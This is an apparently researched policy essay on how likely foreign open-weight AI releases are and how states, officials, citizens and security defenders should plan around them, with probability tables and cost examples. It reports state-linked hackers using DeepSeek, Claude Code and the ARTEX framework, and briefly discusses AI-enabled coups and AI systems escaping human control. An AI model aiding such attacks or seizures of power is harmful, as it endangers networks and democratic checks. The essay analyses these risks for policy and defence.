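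These attacks may not show what published weights make possible. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither iTnews nor Help Net Security reports whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines. If the group paid a hosting company to run the model, that company could have noticed the attacks and cut off access. The case would then be better evidence of weak monitoring than of the danger of downloadable weights.

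In August 2026, NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported on research by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5. The firm found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though other causes may have contributed. The groups preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap to run and had weak safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for them.

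Price alone may not explain this, because a group could rent Hyperstack's 32 chips for about $1,500 a day. DeepSeek's models may have been good enough. Attackers also used closed models. TeamT5 found one group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's network, and another security firm found a ten-person start-up using ChatGPT while it developed hacking tools for sale.

Google's security researchers have seen several groups use ARTEX since late August, including extortionists. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, and someone now sells a commercial edition.

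## How likely a release is, and how soon

People who predict that someone abroad will release a strong model anyway may mean any of three events, whose odds differ greatly. An open-weight model could match today's best closed model within a year. An open-weight model could match the best closed model available on the day of its own release. Or a lab could release a model with an ability that all the leading labs have kept off the market, such as a new skill at breaking into computer systems.

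The table combines the premises that concern the release itself. Each percentage is a judgement rather than a measurement, and assumes that the premises to its left hold.

| Event | At least one lab builds the model | It wants to publish | Its government lets it | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's best closed model within a year | 95% | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| Drawing level with the frontier on release day, at some point in the next year | 25% | 70% | 90% | 16% |
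| Publishing an ability that all leading labs withhold, within a year of its first appearance | 60% | 50% | 60% | 18% |

The remaining premise is that the planner can run the model, which depends on its hardware and staff. A ministry with a 50% chance of having both ready should halve each result.

### Matching today's best closed model

Open-weight models will probably match today's best closed model within a year. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the two groups on an index from Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest of any open-weight model, 337.

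In early June the best closed score was between 323 and 337, so closed models gained 31 to 45 points over the next 177 days. If open-weight models improve at that pace, they will gain the missing 31 points in roughly four to six months. At half the pace they would need roughly eight to twelve months.

Past lags have also been shorter than a year. The five open-weight releases Raschka gives figures for were 64 to 175 days behind the frontier when they came out. Lags on private benchmarks are longer, at eight to ten months, so a smaller delay would push a release past a year. The American rule on overseas data centres could slow the Chinese labs that have usually released the most capable open-weight models.

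The estimate depends less on China because American developers also publish open-weight models. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model, which scored 323, on 1 December. Gaining the 45 points needed to match Fable 5.2 would take an American successor six to eight months at the closed models' recent pace. An American company could therefore choose to publish an open-weight model at today's level within a year, even if Beijing stopped every Chinese release.

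### Drawing level on release day

An open-weight model has come close to a tie with the best closed model once in almost four years. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model matched the best closed score for about two months in 2024. On the index Raschka used, the same model was 71 days behind. If such ties happened at random about once every four years, the chance of one in any given year would be a little over 20 per cent. The table gives a slightly higher chance that a lab builds such a model because Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released, the shortest of Raschka's five lags.

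Closed models also replace one another quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says the median leader of Epoch AI's ranking holds first place for only about seven weeks. It adds that it would be "unprecedented" for an open-weight model to take outright first place on a broad index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, open-weight models held fifth to eighth place on Artificial Analysis' main index, behind four closed models.

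An open-weight developer therefore has to close the gap and publish before the next closed release. Even then, it may prefer to sell access to a model that has no better rival rather than release the weights. A clear lead is also less likely than a tie, and 5 per cent seems a reasonable guess for its probability. All of these figures compare models that the public can use. The odds of matching the best model inside an American lab, released or not, should be much lower.

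### Publishing what the leading labs withhold

Very few labs have published an ability that others withheld. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and held back the largest version because it feared misuse. Two graduate students from Brown University published their own version in August, about six months later. OpenAI published the withheld version's weights 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count. The students could train their own version because GPT-2 took only modest computing power, but students could not do this with a frontier model today.

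The most relevant recent case is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on one test of building attacks. But the case does not show what happens when all the leading labs withhold a capability, because OpenAI was already selling the comparable GPT-5.5.

Some Chinese developers have begun to set limits themselves. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own cyber test, which nobody has independently verified, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The published model still scored higher than its predecessor, so the measures slowed the improvement in hacking ability but did not stop it.

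Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The meaning of this aim depends on whether the frontier includes models that other labs keep private. If it does, Moonshot could publish an equivalent of a withheld American model and still meet the aim. If the frontier includes only models that people can already obtain, such a release, which a planner might be expecting, would go against the aim.

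The 18 per cent estimate is the least reliable in the table. A follower with growing computing power might need about eight months to match a leader whose models it can distil, and about fifteen if it cannot, so its chance of doing so within a year is close to even. The other two percentages for this event are guesses about decisions that no lab or government has yet had to make in public. Optimistic but defensible values of 90, 70 and 80 per cent would raise the estimate to 50 per cent, while pessimistic values of 40, 30 and 40 per cent would lower it to about 5 per cent.

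### Commey's model of waiting

A planner may care less about a release than about any route to an equivalent AI model. In Commey's model, the wait for a substitute is random and each route has a constant rate. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of having a substitute within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

The formula follows from dividing a year into *n* short periods. The chance of success in each period is about λ/*n*, so the chance of failing in all of them is (1 − λ/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ) as the periods get shorter. When several independent routes are open at once, the rate for the first success by any route is the sum of their individual rates.

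Commey uses a baseline rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state hackers, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. Commey calls these values illustrative assumptions and did not estimate them from data.

| Time since the lab withheld the model | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% |
| 6 months | 38% | 30% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |
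| 2 years | 85% | 75% |

Adding the rates shows how much a single route matters. Suppose the adversaries' rate of 0.95 consisted of 0.50 for foreign releases, 0.25 for distillation and 0.20 for theft, a split that Commey does not make. If foreign releases stopped, the rate would fall to 0.45 and the chance of a substitute within a year would fall from 61 to 36 per cent. Many defenders can use only foreign releases, so they would have no route left, while adversaries could still use distillation and theft.

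Commey's main result compares how long adversaries and defenders have access to the capability, with earlier access counting for more. Commey discounts the future at 35 per cent a year, so access a year from now counts for about 70 per cent as much as access today. While the lab withholds its model, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ expects λ / (0.35 × (λ + 0.35)) discounted years of access. This comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for both groups if the lab releases the model immediately. Defenders therefore lose more access than adversaries from withholding in this example. At any positive discount rate, this happens exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do.

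The lab may still have good reason not to publish. Opportunistic criminals may have almost no chance of finding a substitute on their own, so publication would give them nearly all of the new capability. Adversaries may also get more out of the same model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, publication still adds more to the adversaries' expected capability than to the defenders'.

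Commey also considers giving selected defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works only if the defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey assumes that defenders take just under five months on average, a rate of 2.5 a year. With the baseline rate for adversaries, the chance of success is 70 per cent if the public release comes after one year and 60 per cent if it comes after six months.

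Assuming a constant rate keeps the formulas simple but fits the problem poorly. It implies that a substitute is as likely to appear in the week after a breakthrough as in any week a year later, if none has appeared by then. In practice a follower needs time to train a model, so the chance starts near zero and rises. Commey suggests using a rate that changes over time. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although a real one may be good at finding software flaws but poor at carrying out a whole attack.

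The baseline rates imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months, much longer than the usual lag of published models. An average wait of five months would mean a rate of 2.4 a year and a 91 per cent chance of a substitute within a year. That is close to the estimated chance of matching today's best closed model, though both calculations use similar lag figures. Commey warns against using release dates in this way, because the date a model is published does not show when a particular hospital or criminal group can use it.

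Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a foreign lab publishes weights, both groups can download them on the same day. The assumption also excludes any event that affects several routes at once, such as a government order that stops many labs from publishing.

### When one government decides for many labs

Only one lab has to publish a model for it to become public. Suppose five labs each have a 30 per cent chance of publishing a certain kind of model in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that none publishes is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, so the chance of at least one release is 83 per cent. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative.

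If one government has authority over all five labs, and there is an even chance that it blocks them all, the chance of at least one release falls by half, from 83 to 42 per cent. Part of this fall comes from each lab's own chance of publishing dropping to 15 per cent. Five independent labs with that chance would still produce at least one release 56 per cent of the time. The rest of the fall, from 56 to 42 per cent, happens because the labs are all blocked in the same years.

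Adding more labs under the same government barely raises the chance of a release. A sixth lab would raise it from 42 to 44 per cent, and even a hundred could not raise it above 50 per cent. Adding one lab in another country, with its own 30 per cent chance, would raise it from 42 to 59 per cent. A planner should therefore count both the labs that might release a capability and the governments that could stop them.

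The leading open-weight developers are mostly in China. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one without two American releases that October: Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's first model, Beam. Amazon's Ergo has since taken the American lead, but it is about three months behind the Chinese leader on Raschka's measure. American developers therefore make it more likely that someone will match today's best model within a year, but they add less to the chance of a tie on release day.

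In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy, said that as open-weight models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may come to agree with the United States that they are too dangerous to release (quoted in Shen, 2026).

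The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is some newer evidence that Beijing will let labs publish very large models. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, which puts it above the threshold in China's draft licensing rules. Moonshot announced it about a week after the draft came out and published the weights on 4 November, the deadline it had set itself. The licensing rules were not yet in force, but the duty to register certain exports was, and officials evidently did not stop the release. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would allow the release of dangerous models, because Moonshot had already reduced the model's hacking ability.

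Events other than a refusal in Beijing could hold back several labs at once. The American rule on overseas data centres affects every Chinese lab that rents foreign chips. If the leading American labs withheld a new ability, none of their followers could distil it. The American government could also try to restrict the country's open-weight developers as a group.

### Why past releases mislead

Neither developers nor their governments thought almost any of the open-weight models released so far were too dangerous to publish. Past releases are therefore a good basis for predicting when similar models will be released, but they reveal little about whether a capability will be released if it alarms the people who could stop it.

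Officials in Beijing might let labs publish every model, or they might block only those that could seriously threaten China's own networks. Both policies would produce the same list of approved releases until a lab tried to publish such a model, so more ordinary releases would not help an observer tell which policy Beijing follows.

The difference is most likely to appear in the ability to attack computer systems. Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber threats to Chinese interests will eventually lead Beijing to restrict releases. He is less persuaded by the common theory that officials will act because open-weight models might help dissidents, since the state already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to organise.

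Developers have their own reasons not to release a model that is dangerously good at hacking. A state may want to use it secretly, a company may be able to charge security firms a high price for it, and nobody wants to be blamed for a damaging attack. These reasons become stronger as the model becomes more dangerous. A lab that has regularly released its coding models may therefore withhold the next one if it is much better at breaking into banks' systems.

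But this argument assumes that the lab and its government recognise the danger before publication. Hacking skill can grow out of general coding skill, and a limited set of tests may miss it. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks only a month after Kimi K3 had built none. A lab could publish a dangerous ability by mistake, particularly if it was hurrying to beat a competitor. This is one reason not to put the chance that a lab publishes a withheld ability close to zero.

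### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin of Doubleword fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December. On that date, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The two used different indexes from the same company, but that difference does not easily explain a three-month gap. Dborin had not taken the forecast seriously, and the steady five-month lag he found across 18 benchmarks turned out to be a better predictor.

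Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly estimated in August that closed models led by about six months, and expected that lead to persist. By Raschka's measure, six months was too long, but it was closer to the result than Dborin's straight-line projection.

According to Webster, observers have speculated since January 2025 that the Chinese government would force its labs to stop releasing their models openly. It had not done so by early December 2026, although several labs had withheld particular models or abilities for their own reasons. The government's draft rules would give it a new way to restrict releases.

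The few prediction markets on these questions are weak evidence. In late 2025, a play-money market on Manifold, *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), gave a 54 per cent chance that a model with at least 2.5 trillion parameters would be published. Moonshot published Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, on 27 July, less than four weeks after the deadline. The traders were nearly right about the size of the coming models, but a planner who needed one by the end of June would not have had it.

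Forecasts about regulation can be hard to score. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave an 89 per cent chance that the United States would deny trained models to at least some foreign entities. They correctly expected a rule, but the Commerce Department dropped its rule on closed weights before companies had to comply, so the rule never blocked a transfer.

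Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, had a question on whether the US government would remove public access to a major Chinese model in 2026. Orrery's *The market moved* recorded a July price that implied a 22 per cent chance, but traders had bet only about $25 in total, so one person with a few dollars could have set that price. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. No well-traded market appears to exist on whether Beijing will block a release.

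FutureSearch has examined whether an open-weight model will hold first place on a broad index for a total of 91 days in 2027. That is nearly twice as long as the median leader holds first place, so an open-weight model could match the frontier, or even lead it for a month, without meeting the condition.

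## Whether anyone should plan on a release

Whether to plan on a release depends on how likely it is and what the planner loses if it never comes. A school hoping for a better free tutor next year loses little. A tax office with no other way to process returns could lose months of work. A forecast that justifies one plan may not justify another, because the dependent state, the official who calls control futile, the citizen who fears a monopoly and the defender each need something different from a release.

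### The dependent state

A state without a frontier lab wants something to fall back on if a foreign government cuts off its supplier, as Washington did in June 2026. Planning on a release means assuming that some lab will by then have published a model good enough to replace the one the state lost. Woodward and Rogoyski advised against this in August 2026, saying that planners should treat the availability of any particular open model as a "policy variable" because governments can change it.

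China and the United States could each restrict access to open models. Beijing might stop its labs from publishing them, for example after someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Washington might restrict which foreign models American companies and allies may use. Many customers reach the largest open models through American hosts, so Washington could cut a dependent state off from both its closed supplier and the open models it would fall back on.

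China's draft licensing rules made this risk more visible. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the export catalogue as a set of foreign dependencies that Beijing can exploit. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of models, but is not doing so. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) says Indian companies that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models now face uncertainty about future releases.

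None of this affects weights that a state has already stored. Kimi K3's file, for example, fits on an ordinary hard drive. A state with a copy can test what it can do before an emergency, and no other government can withdraw it. A future release, by contrast, has no fixed date, abilities or licence. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend keeping local copies and enough machines to run them, rather than relying on a hosting service.

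A stored model also ages, and such a fallback has been called "a floor, not parity". Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, prioritizing updates and reviewing code, does not need the best model. But if models' ability to attack networks keeps doubling every seven months, the best model in two years will be about eleven times as capable of such attacks as today's best, and an adversary may have it.

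Tse and colleagues point out that when many applications are built on a few base models, one unresolved flaw can cause failures in many places at once. If twenty ministries store the same popular model, an attacker who learns how to mislead it can try the same trick on all twenty. Storing models from two or three developers reduces this risk.

Labs have published strong models regularly for years, and American developers could partly replace Chinese ones, so there is good reason to expect newer models. States still need to prepare, because one without stored weights or machines would have months of work ahead of it on the day of a release. A state that already has both can treat the release as an upgrade.

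### The official who calls control futile

Officials and developers who think control is futile argue that holding back achieves nothing because others will publish anyway. The argument depends on four premises.

1. Someone else can supply an equivalent.
2. They will do so whatever we decide.
3. They will do so too soon for the delay to be worth anything.
4. Their version will do about as much good and harm as ours.

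People sometimes assert the first premise without checking it. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner discussed a plan to sell hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. American companies said that China would offer the same deal if the United States refused, but China could not make the chips. The premise is much stronger for an AI model at today's level, because a Chinese lab will probably be able to build one within a year or so.

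The second premise also has some support. Özcan and colleagues observe that when one company considers a model too dangerous to release openly, another can publish an equivalent with minimal evaluation. But labs respond to one another, since the first to publish makes publishing easier for the rest. If every lab expects another to publish, one of them eventually will, and its release will seem to confirm the argument even if all of them would have been willing to wait.

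Controlling a technology can also encourage others to build a replacement. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the power to deny the service. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the possibility of denial was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems. This supports the argument that control is futile in the long run, but Europe's Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even a restriction that eventually fails "fails slowly", and that a state locked out in the meantime suffers real harm.

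The third premise is usually the weakest, because a delay can be valuable even when a release is certain. Suppose a model can break into 1,000 systems, each break-in does $100,000 of damage, and attackers hit every exposed system as soon as they get the model. Publishing the model today would cause $100 million of damage. If defenders already know about the weaknesses and repair half of the remaining systems every three months, 250 will still be exposed after six months. A foreign release then would cause $25 million of damage, so holding the model back would have prevented $75 million.

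Waiting also deprives legitimate users of the model's benefits. If those benefits are worth $10 million a month, a six-month delay costs users $60 million, but is still slightly better than immediate release. Another six months would reduce the exposed systems to about 63 and prevent a further $19 million of damage, but would cost users another $60 million. In this invented example, the developer should hold the model back for a few months and then publish.

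Delay helps little if nobody uses the time to repair anything. If all 1,000 systems are old machines that their makers no longer update, the same attacks happen later. Delay also does little against attackers who already have an equivalent capability, as state hackers may in Commey's model. An official who wants to argue that control is futile therefore has to show who already has the capability and what defenders would do with more time.

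The fourth premise fails when a foreign developer removes a dangerous ability before publication, as Moonshot partly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) allows comparisons with hypothetical alternatives as well as existing ones, and includes the defences people are likely to develop. An official can therefore include an expected foreign model in the comparison, as long as they use its likely release date and abilities and allow for the chance that it never appears.

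Replaceability also does not determine how much total risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that a company or regulator must first set a stable threshold for tolerable risk.

### The citizen who wants a counterweight

Some people hope for foreign releases because they fear that their own government, or one company, will control an AI system so much better than anyone else's that courts, newspapers and opposition parties cannot resist it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

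In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that if everyone had access to the same powerful AI abilities, different groups could keep one another in check, and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. Forethought is worried about exclusive access. It expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects, and those projects to keep their most powerful abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, to themselves.

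A foreign open-weight model would restore the balance only if it were close enough to the best one. A four-month lag may be close enough today, but could be too long if AI systems take over AI research. Forethought cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, one of its authors, of a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would then bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. In that case, a model four months behind would trail the best one by roughly as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. The estimate is speculative, but a counterweight would matter most in that situation.

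The citizens would also need hardware. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000 chips. Suppose a group of universities and newspapers has 800. In the Turkish test of Kimi K3, eight chips could run 32 agents at once. At that rate, the group could run 3,200 agents and Colossus 2 could run 2.2 million, even if both used the same model.

Research on open AI models reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary markets. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that limited access to computing power concentrates influence in a few hands even when the models are open. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an argument by Widder and colleagues that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research finding that closed models had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent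 of revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. These works mostly concern commercial power, so they are only indirect evidence about a government that tries to escape its constitutional limits.

The best reply is that a weaker model can still be a useful counterweight. A newspaper can search leaked documents with a year-old model, and an opposition party can use one to check official statistics. A government can ban the model, but it can't switch off private copies.

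Open models can also limit what a dominant company charges. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes evidence from one marketplace that customers' use of closed models varies with how those models compare with open ones in price and ability, which suggests that the two compete.

Open releases from foreign labs are a reasonable check on a company's prices and some help to people who scrutinise a government. They offer little protection against a government that has police, soldiers and exclusive use of a much better model. They also depend on a foreign government continuing to allow them. Domestic checks are more useful against such a government, especially outside auditors with access to the leading model. But Forethought warns that if one project gets far ahead of the others, nobody outside it will have the expertise to audit it.

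### The defender

Security teams often make the opposite mistake and plan on no leak. They may postpone expensive repairs because only a few trusted organisations have a dangerous model. This is risky because, as Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, so governments cannot keep that ability rare for long. They can still keep track of who is building the most powerful model, because such a project needs an enormous data centre.

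Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a weapon, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She thinks a permanent attempt to keep dangerous AI from spreading would become similarly intrusive and still fail.

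She calls the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". The buffer can begin earlier, when tests make clear that the capability is coming. Defenders had about four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. A clear forecast from evaluators six months before Mythos Preview would have given them about ten.

Governments can therefore lengthen a buffer by forecasting earlier or by delaying the wide release of a capability. Toner supports limited delays for this purpose. She suggests using the time, for example, to train power grid operators and build new defensive tools into common software. She also suggests screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment to defend against biological threats. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the list only to illustrate the scale of the effort.

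Defenders should plan for a short buffer. Raschka measured lags of 64 to 175 days, so a 60-day repair programme would have finished in time in every case, and a 180-day programme in none. Those lags come from a general index, so the buffer for a particular kind of attack could be shorter.

A buffer can also end without a release. Toner mentions that a new technique might suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking. She also thinks defenders could be overwhelmed if several dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, and she does not expect adaptation to work as well against the risk that AI systems escape human control.

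Some attackers will still have to wait after a release because they can't afford to run the model, but that protection also weakens as prices fall. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and about 40-fold on mid-range benchmarks. At the 40-fold rate, work that costs $1,500 a day would cost less than $40 a day a year later, usually because a smaller model could then do it.

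Some defenders can use the buffer better than others. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls this a useful precedent but points out that it lets a few private actors decide who can prepare. A hospital outside the programme couldn't test its own network with the model, although it benefited when participants fixed software it used.

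### Where the plans go wrong

None of these planners controls when a model comes out or what it can do. A ministry that had included Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark in its plans would have had to explain a gap it could not close.

A release may also be least likely when a dependent state needs it most. The kind of cyber ability that leads Washington to cut off foreign customers might also lead Beijing to stop its labs from publishing an equivalent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ability like this causes alarm in one year in ten, and that the chance of a suitable release is 90 per cent in a normal year and 20 per cent in an alarming one. The average chance is 83 per cent. But if four out of five cut-offs happen in alarming years, the chance of a release in a year with a cut-off is only 34 per cent. Whenever one event causes both the cut-off and the refusal to publish,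 the average overstates the chance of a release after a cut-off.

A release gives attackers the same file as everyone else. It simultaneously reaches all four kinds of user that Tse and colleagues describe, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to well-resourced groups with as much expertise and hardware as a developer.

Defenders gain from the file as well. In July 2026 a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models. Tse and colleagues think that an open release can reduce overall risk if defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers gain access to them. A planner can't assume that defences will improve that fast, since a ministry usually takes longer than a criminal group to start using a new model.

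A dependent state should therefore prepare as if no release will come, because it suffers most if it wrongly expects one. A defender suffers most if a release comes when it expected none, so it should prepare as if one will come soon. This holds even if both believe the same forecast. Most governments are in both positions, and they can store weights and repair their networks at the same time.

### Waiting or buying: an example

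Suppose a ministry knows that its foreign supplier will cut it off in January. It can buy inference capacity now and run a stored model, or it can wait for someone to publish a better one. Each month without an adequate model costs the ministry $10 million in delayed work. Machines and staff cost $3 million a month, or $36 million for the year. The $36 million is within the range of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars that Woodward and Rogoyski give for national inference capacity. The other figures are invented.

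If a suitable new model is released, it comes out four months after the cut-off. A ministry that already has machines and staff needs one more month to test it, while one that has waited needs six months to get the machines and staff. The table gives the total cost for the year in millions of dollars.

| Choice | New release after four months | No new release |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 106 | 120 |
| Buy, when the stored model cannot do the work | 86 | 156 |
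| Buy, when the stored model prevents 60 per cent of the loss | 56 | 84 |

If there is a release, a ministry that waits for it loses ten months of work, worth $100 million, and then pays $6 million to run the model for two months. If the ministry buys instead and its stored model can't do the work, it pays $36 million for the year and loses five months of work, worth $50 million.

Let *p* be the probability of the release. When the stored model is useless for the job, waiting costs 120 − 14*p* on average and buying costs 156 − 70*p*, so waiting is cheaper when *p* is below 36/56, or about 64 per cent. The more likely the release, the stronger the case for buying machines in advance rather than waiting, because the weights are no use without them.

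When the stored model can prevent 60 per cent of the loss, buying is cheaper at every probability. This is probably usual for translation, summaries and ordinary programming. For a withheld ability to find weaknesses in software, there may be no stored model that is good enough. The chance that someone publishes an equivalent within a year is only about 18 per cent on the earlier estimate. The ministry shouldn't buy machines just for that purpose, and could spend the money on security instead.

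The result changes if a trustworthy domestic cloud company can supply machines within a month of the release. Waiting then costs $71 million if there is a release, and when the stored model is useless, waiting is better than buying whatever the probability of a release. But someone in the country must already have bought those machines, and other customers may want them at the same time.

The ministry doesn't know whether its supplier will cut it off. If it is cut off and has a useful stored model, the machines are worth $72 million without a new release and $86 million with one. They cost $36 million whether or not there is a cut-off or a release. Buying them is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is above 50 per cent without a release, or above 42 per cent with a certain one. If the machines also do other work worth $27 million during the year, those thresholds fall to about 13 and 10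 per cent. The ministry should therefore spend more effort on estimating the chance of a cut-off and finding everyday work for the machines than on predicting the next release.

### What to do instead

Woodward and Rogoyski propose several layers of protection because each has gaps. They advise important organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. These organisations should regularly practise switching to the fallback. A drill can reveal that a stored model handles long documents badly or that the only engineer who can start it has left.

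A modest national data centre can run that fallback for government offices and critical infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and that a programme to test models and train specialists costs tens of millions a year. The United Kingdom has taken roughly this approach. Its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British officials don't claim that this investment will put the country level with the leading labs.

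A country's own computers cannot guarantee access to the best foreign models, so dependent states also need agreements with the governments that control those models. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest treating access like supplies of energy or weapons. An agreement would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks it. Some states have leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. A small state with nothing comparable may have to accept conditions, as the Emirates did. No agreement is completely reliable, because the government that signs it can still decide that an emergency comes first.

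Small states can pool their money. The European Union plans four or five large AI data centres with about 100,000 chips each, and India has a supercomputer with Emirati funding and American chips. Pooling works well for testing and training, because members can take turns, but less well in an emergency that affects them all. If ten states share a centre large enough for one of them and all lose their supplier on the same day, each gets a tenth of what it needs. They should either build enough capacity for everyone or agree beforehand whose hospitals and power grids come first.

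Basic security doesn't depend on a supplier or a release. The AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski review succeeded by exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates, default passwords and services wrongly exposed to the internet. They think a state with limited resources almost certainly buys more protection today by securing critical infrastructure than by training a model. They also recommend limits on an organisation's own AI agents, including narrow permissions that staff can revoke, separate networks and enough monitoring to notice unexpected behaviour.
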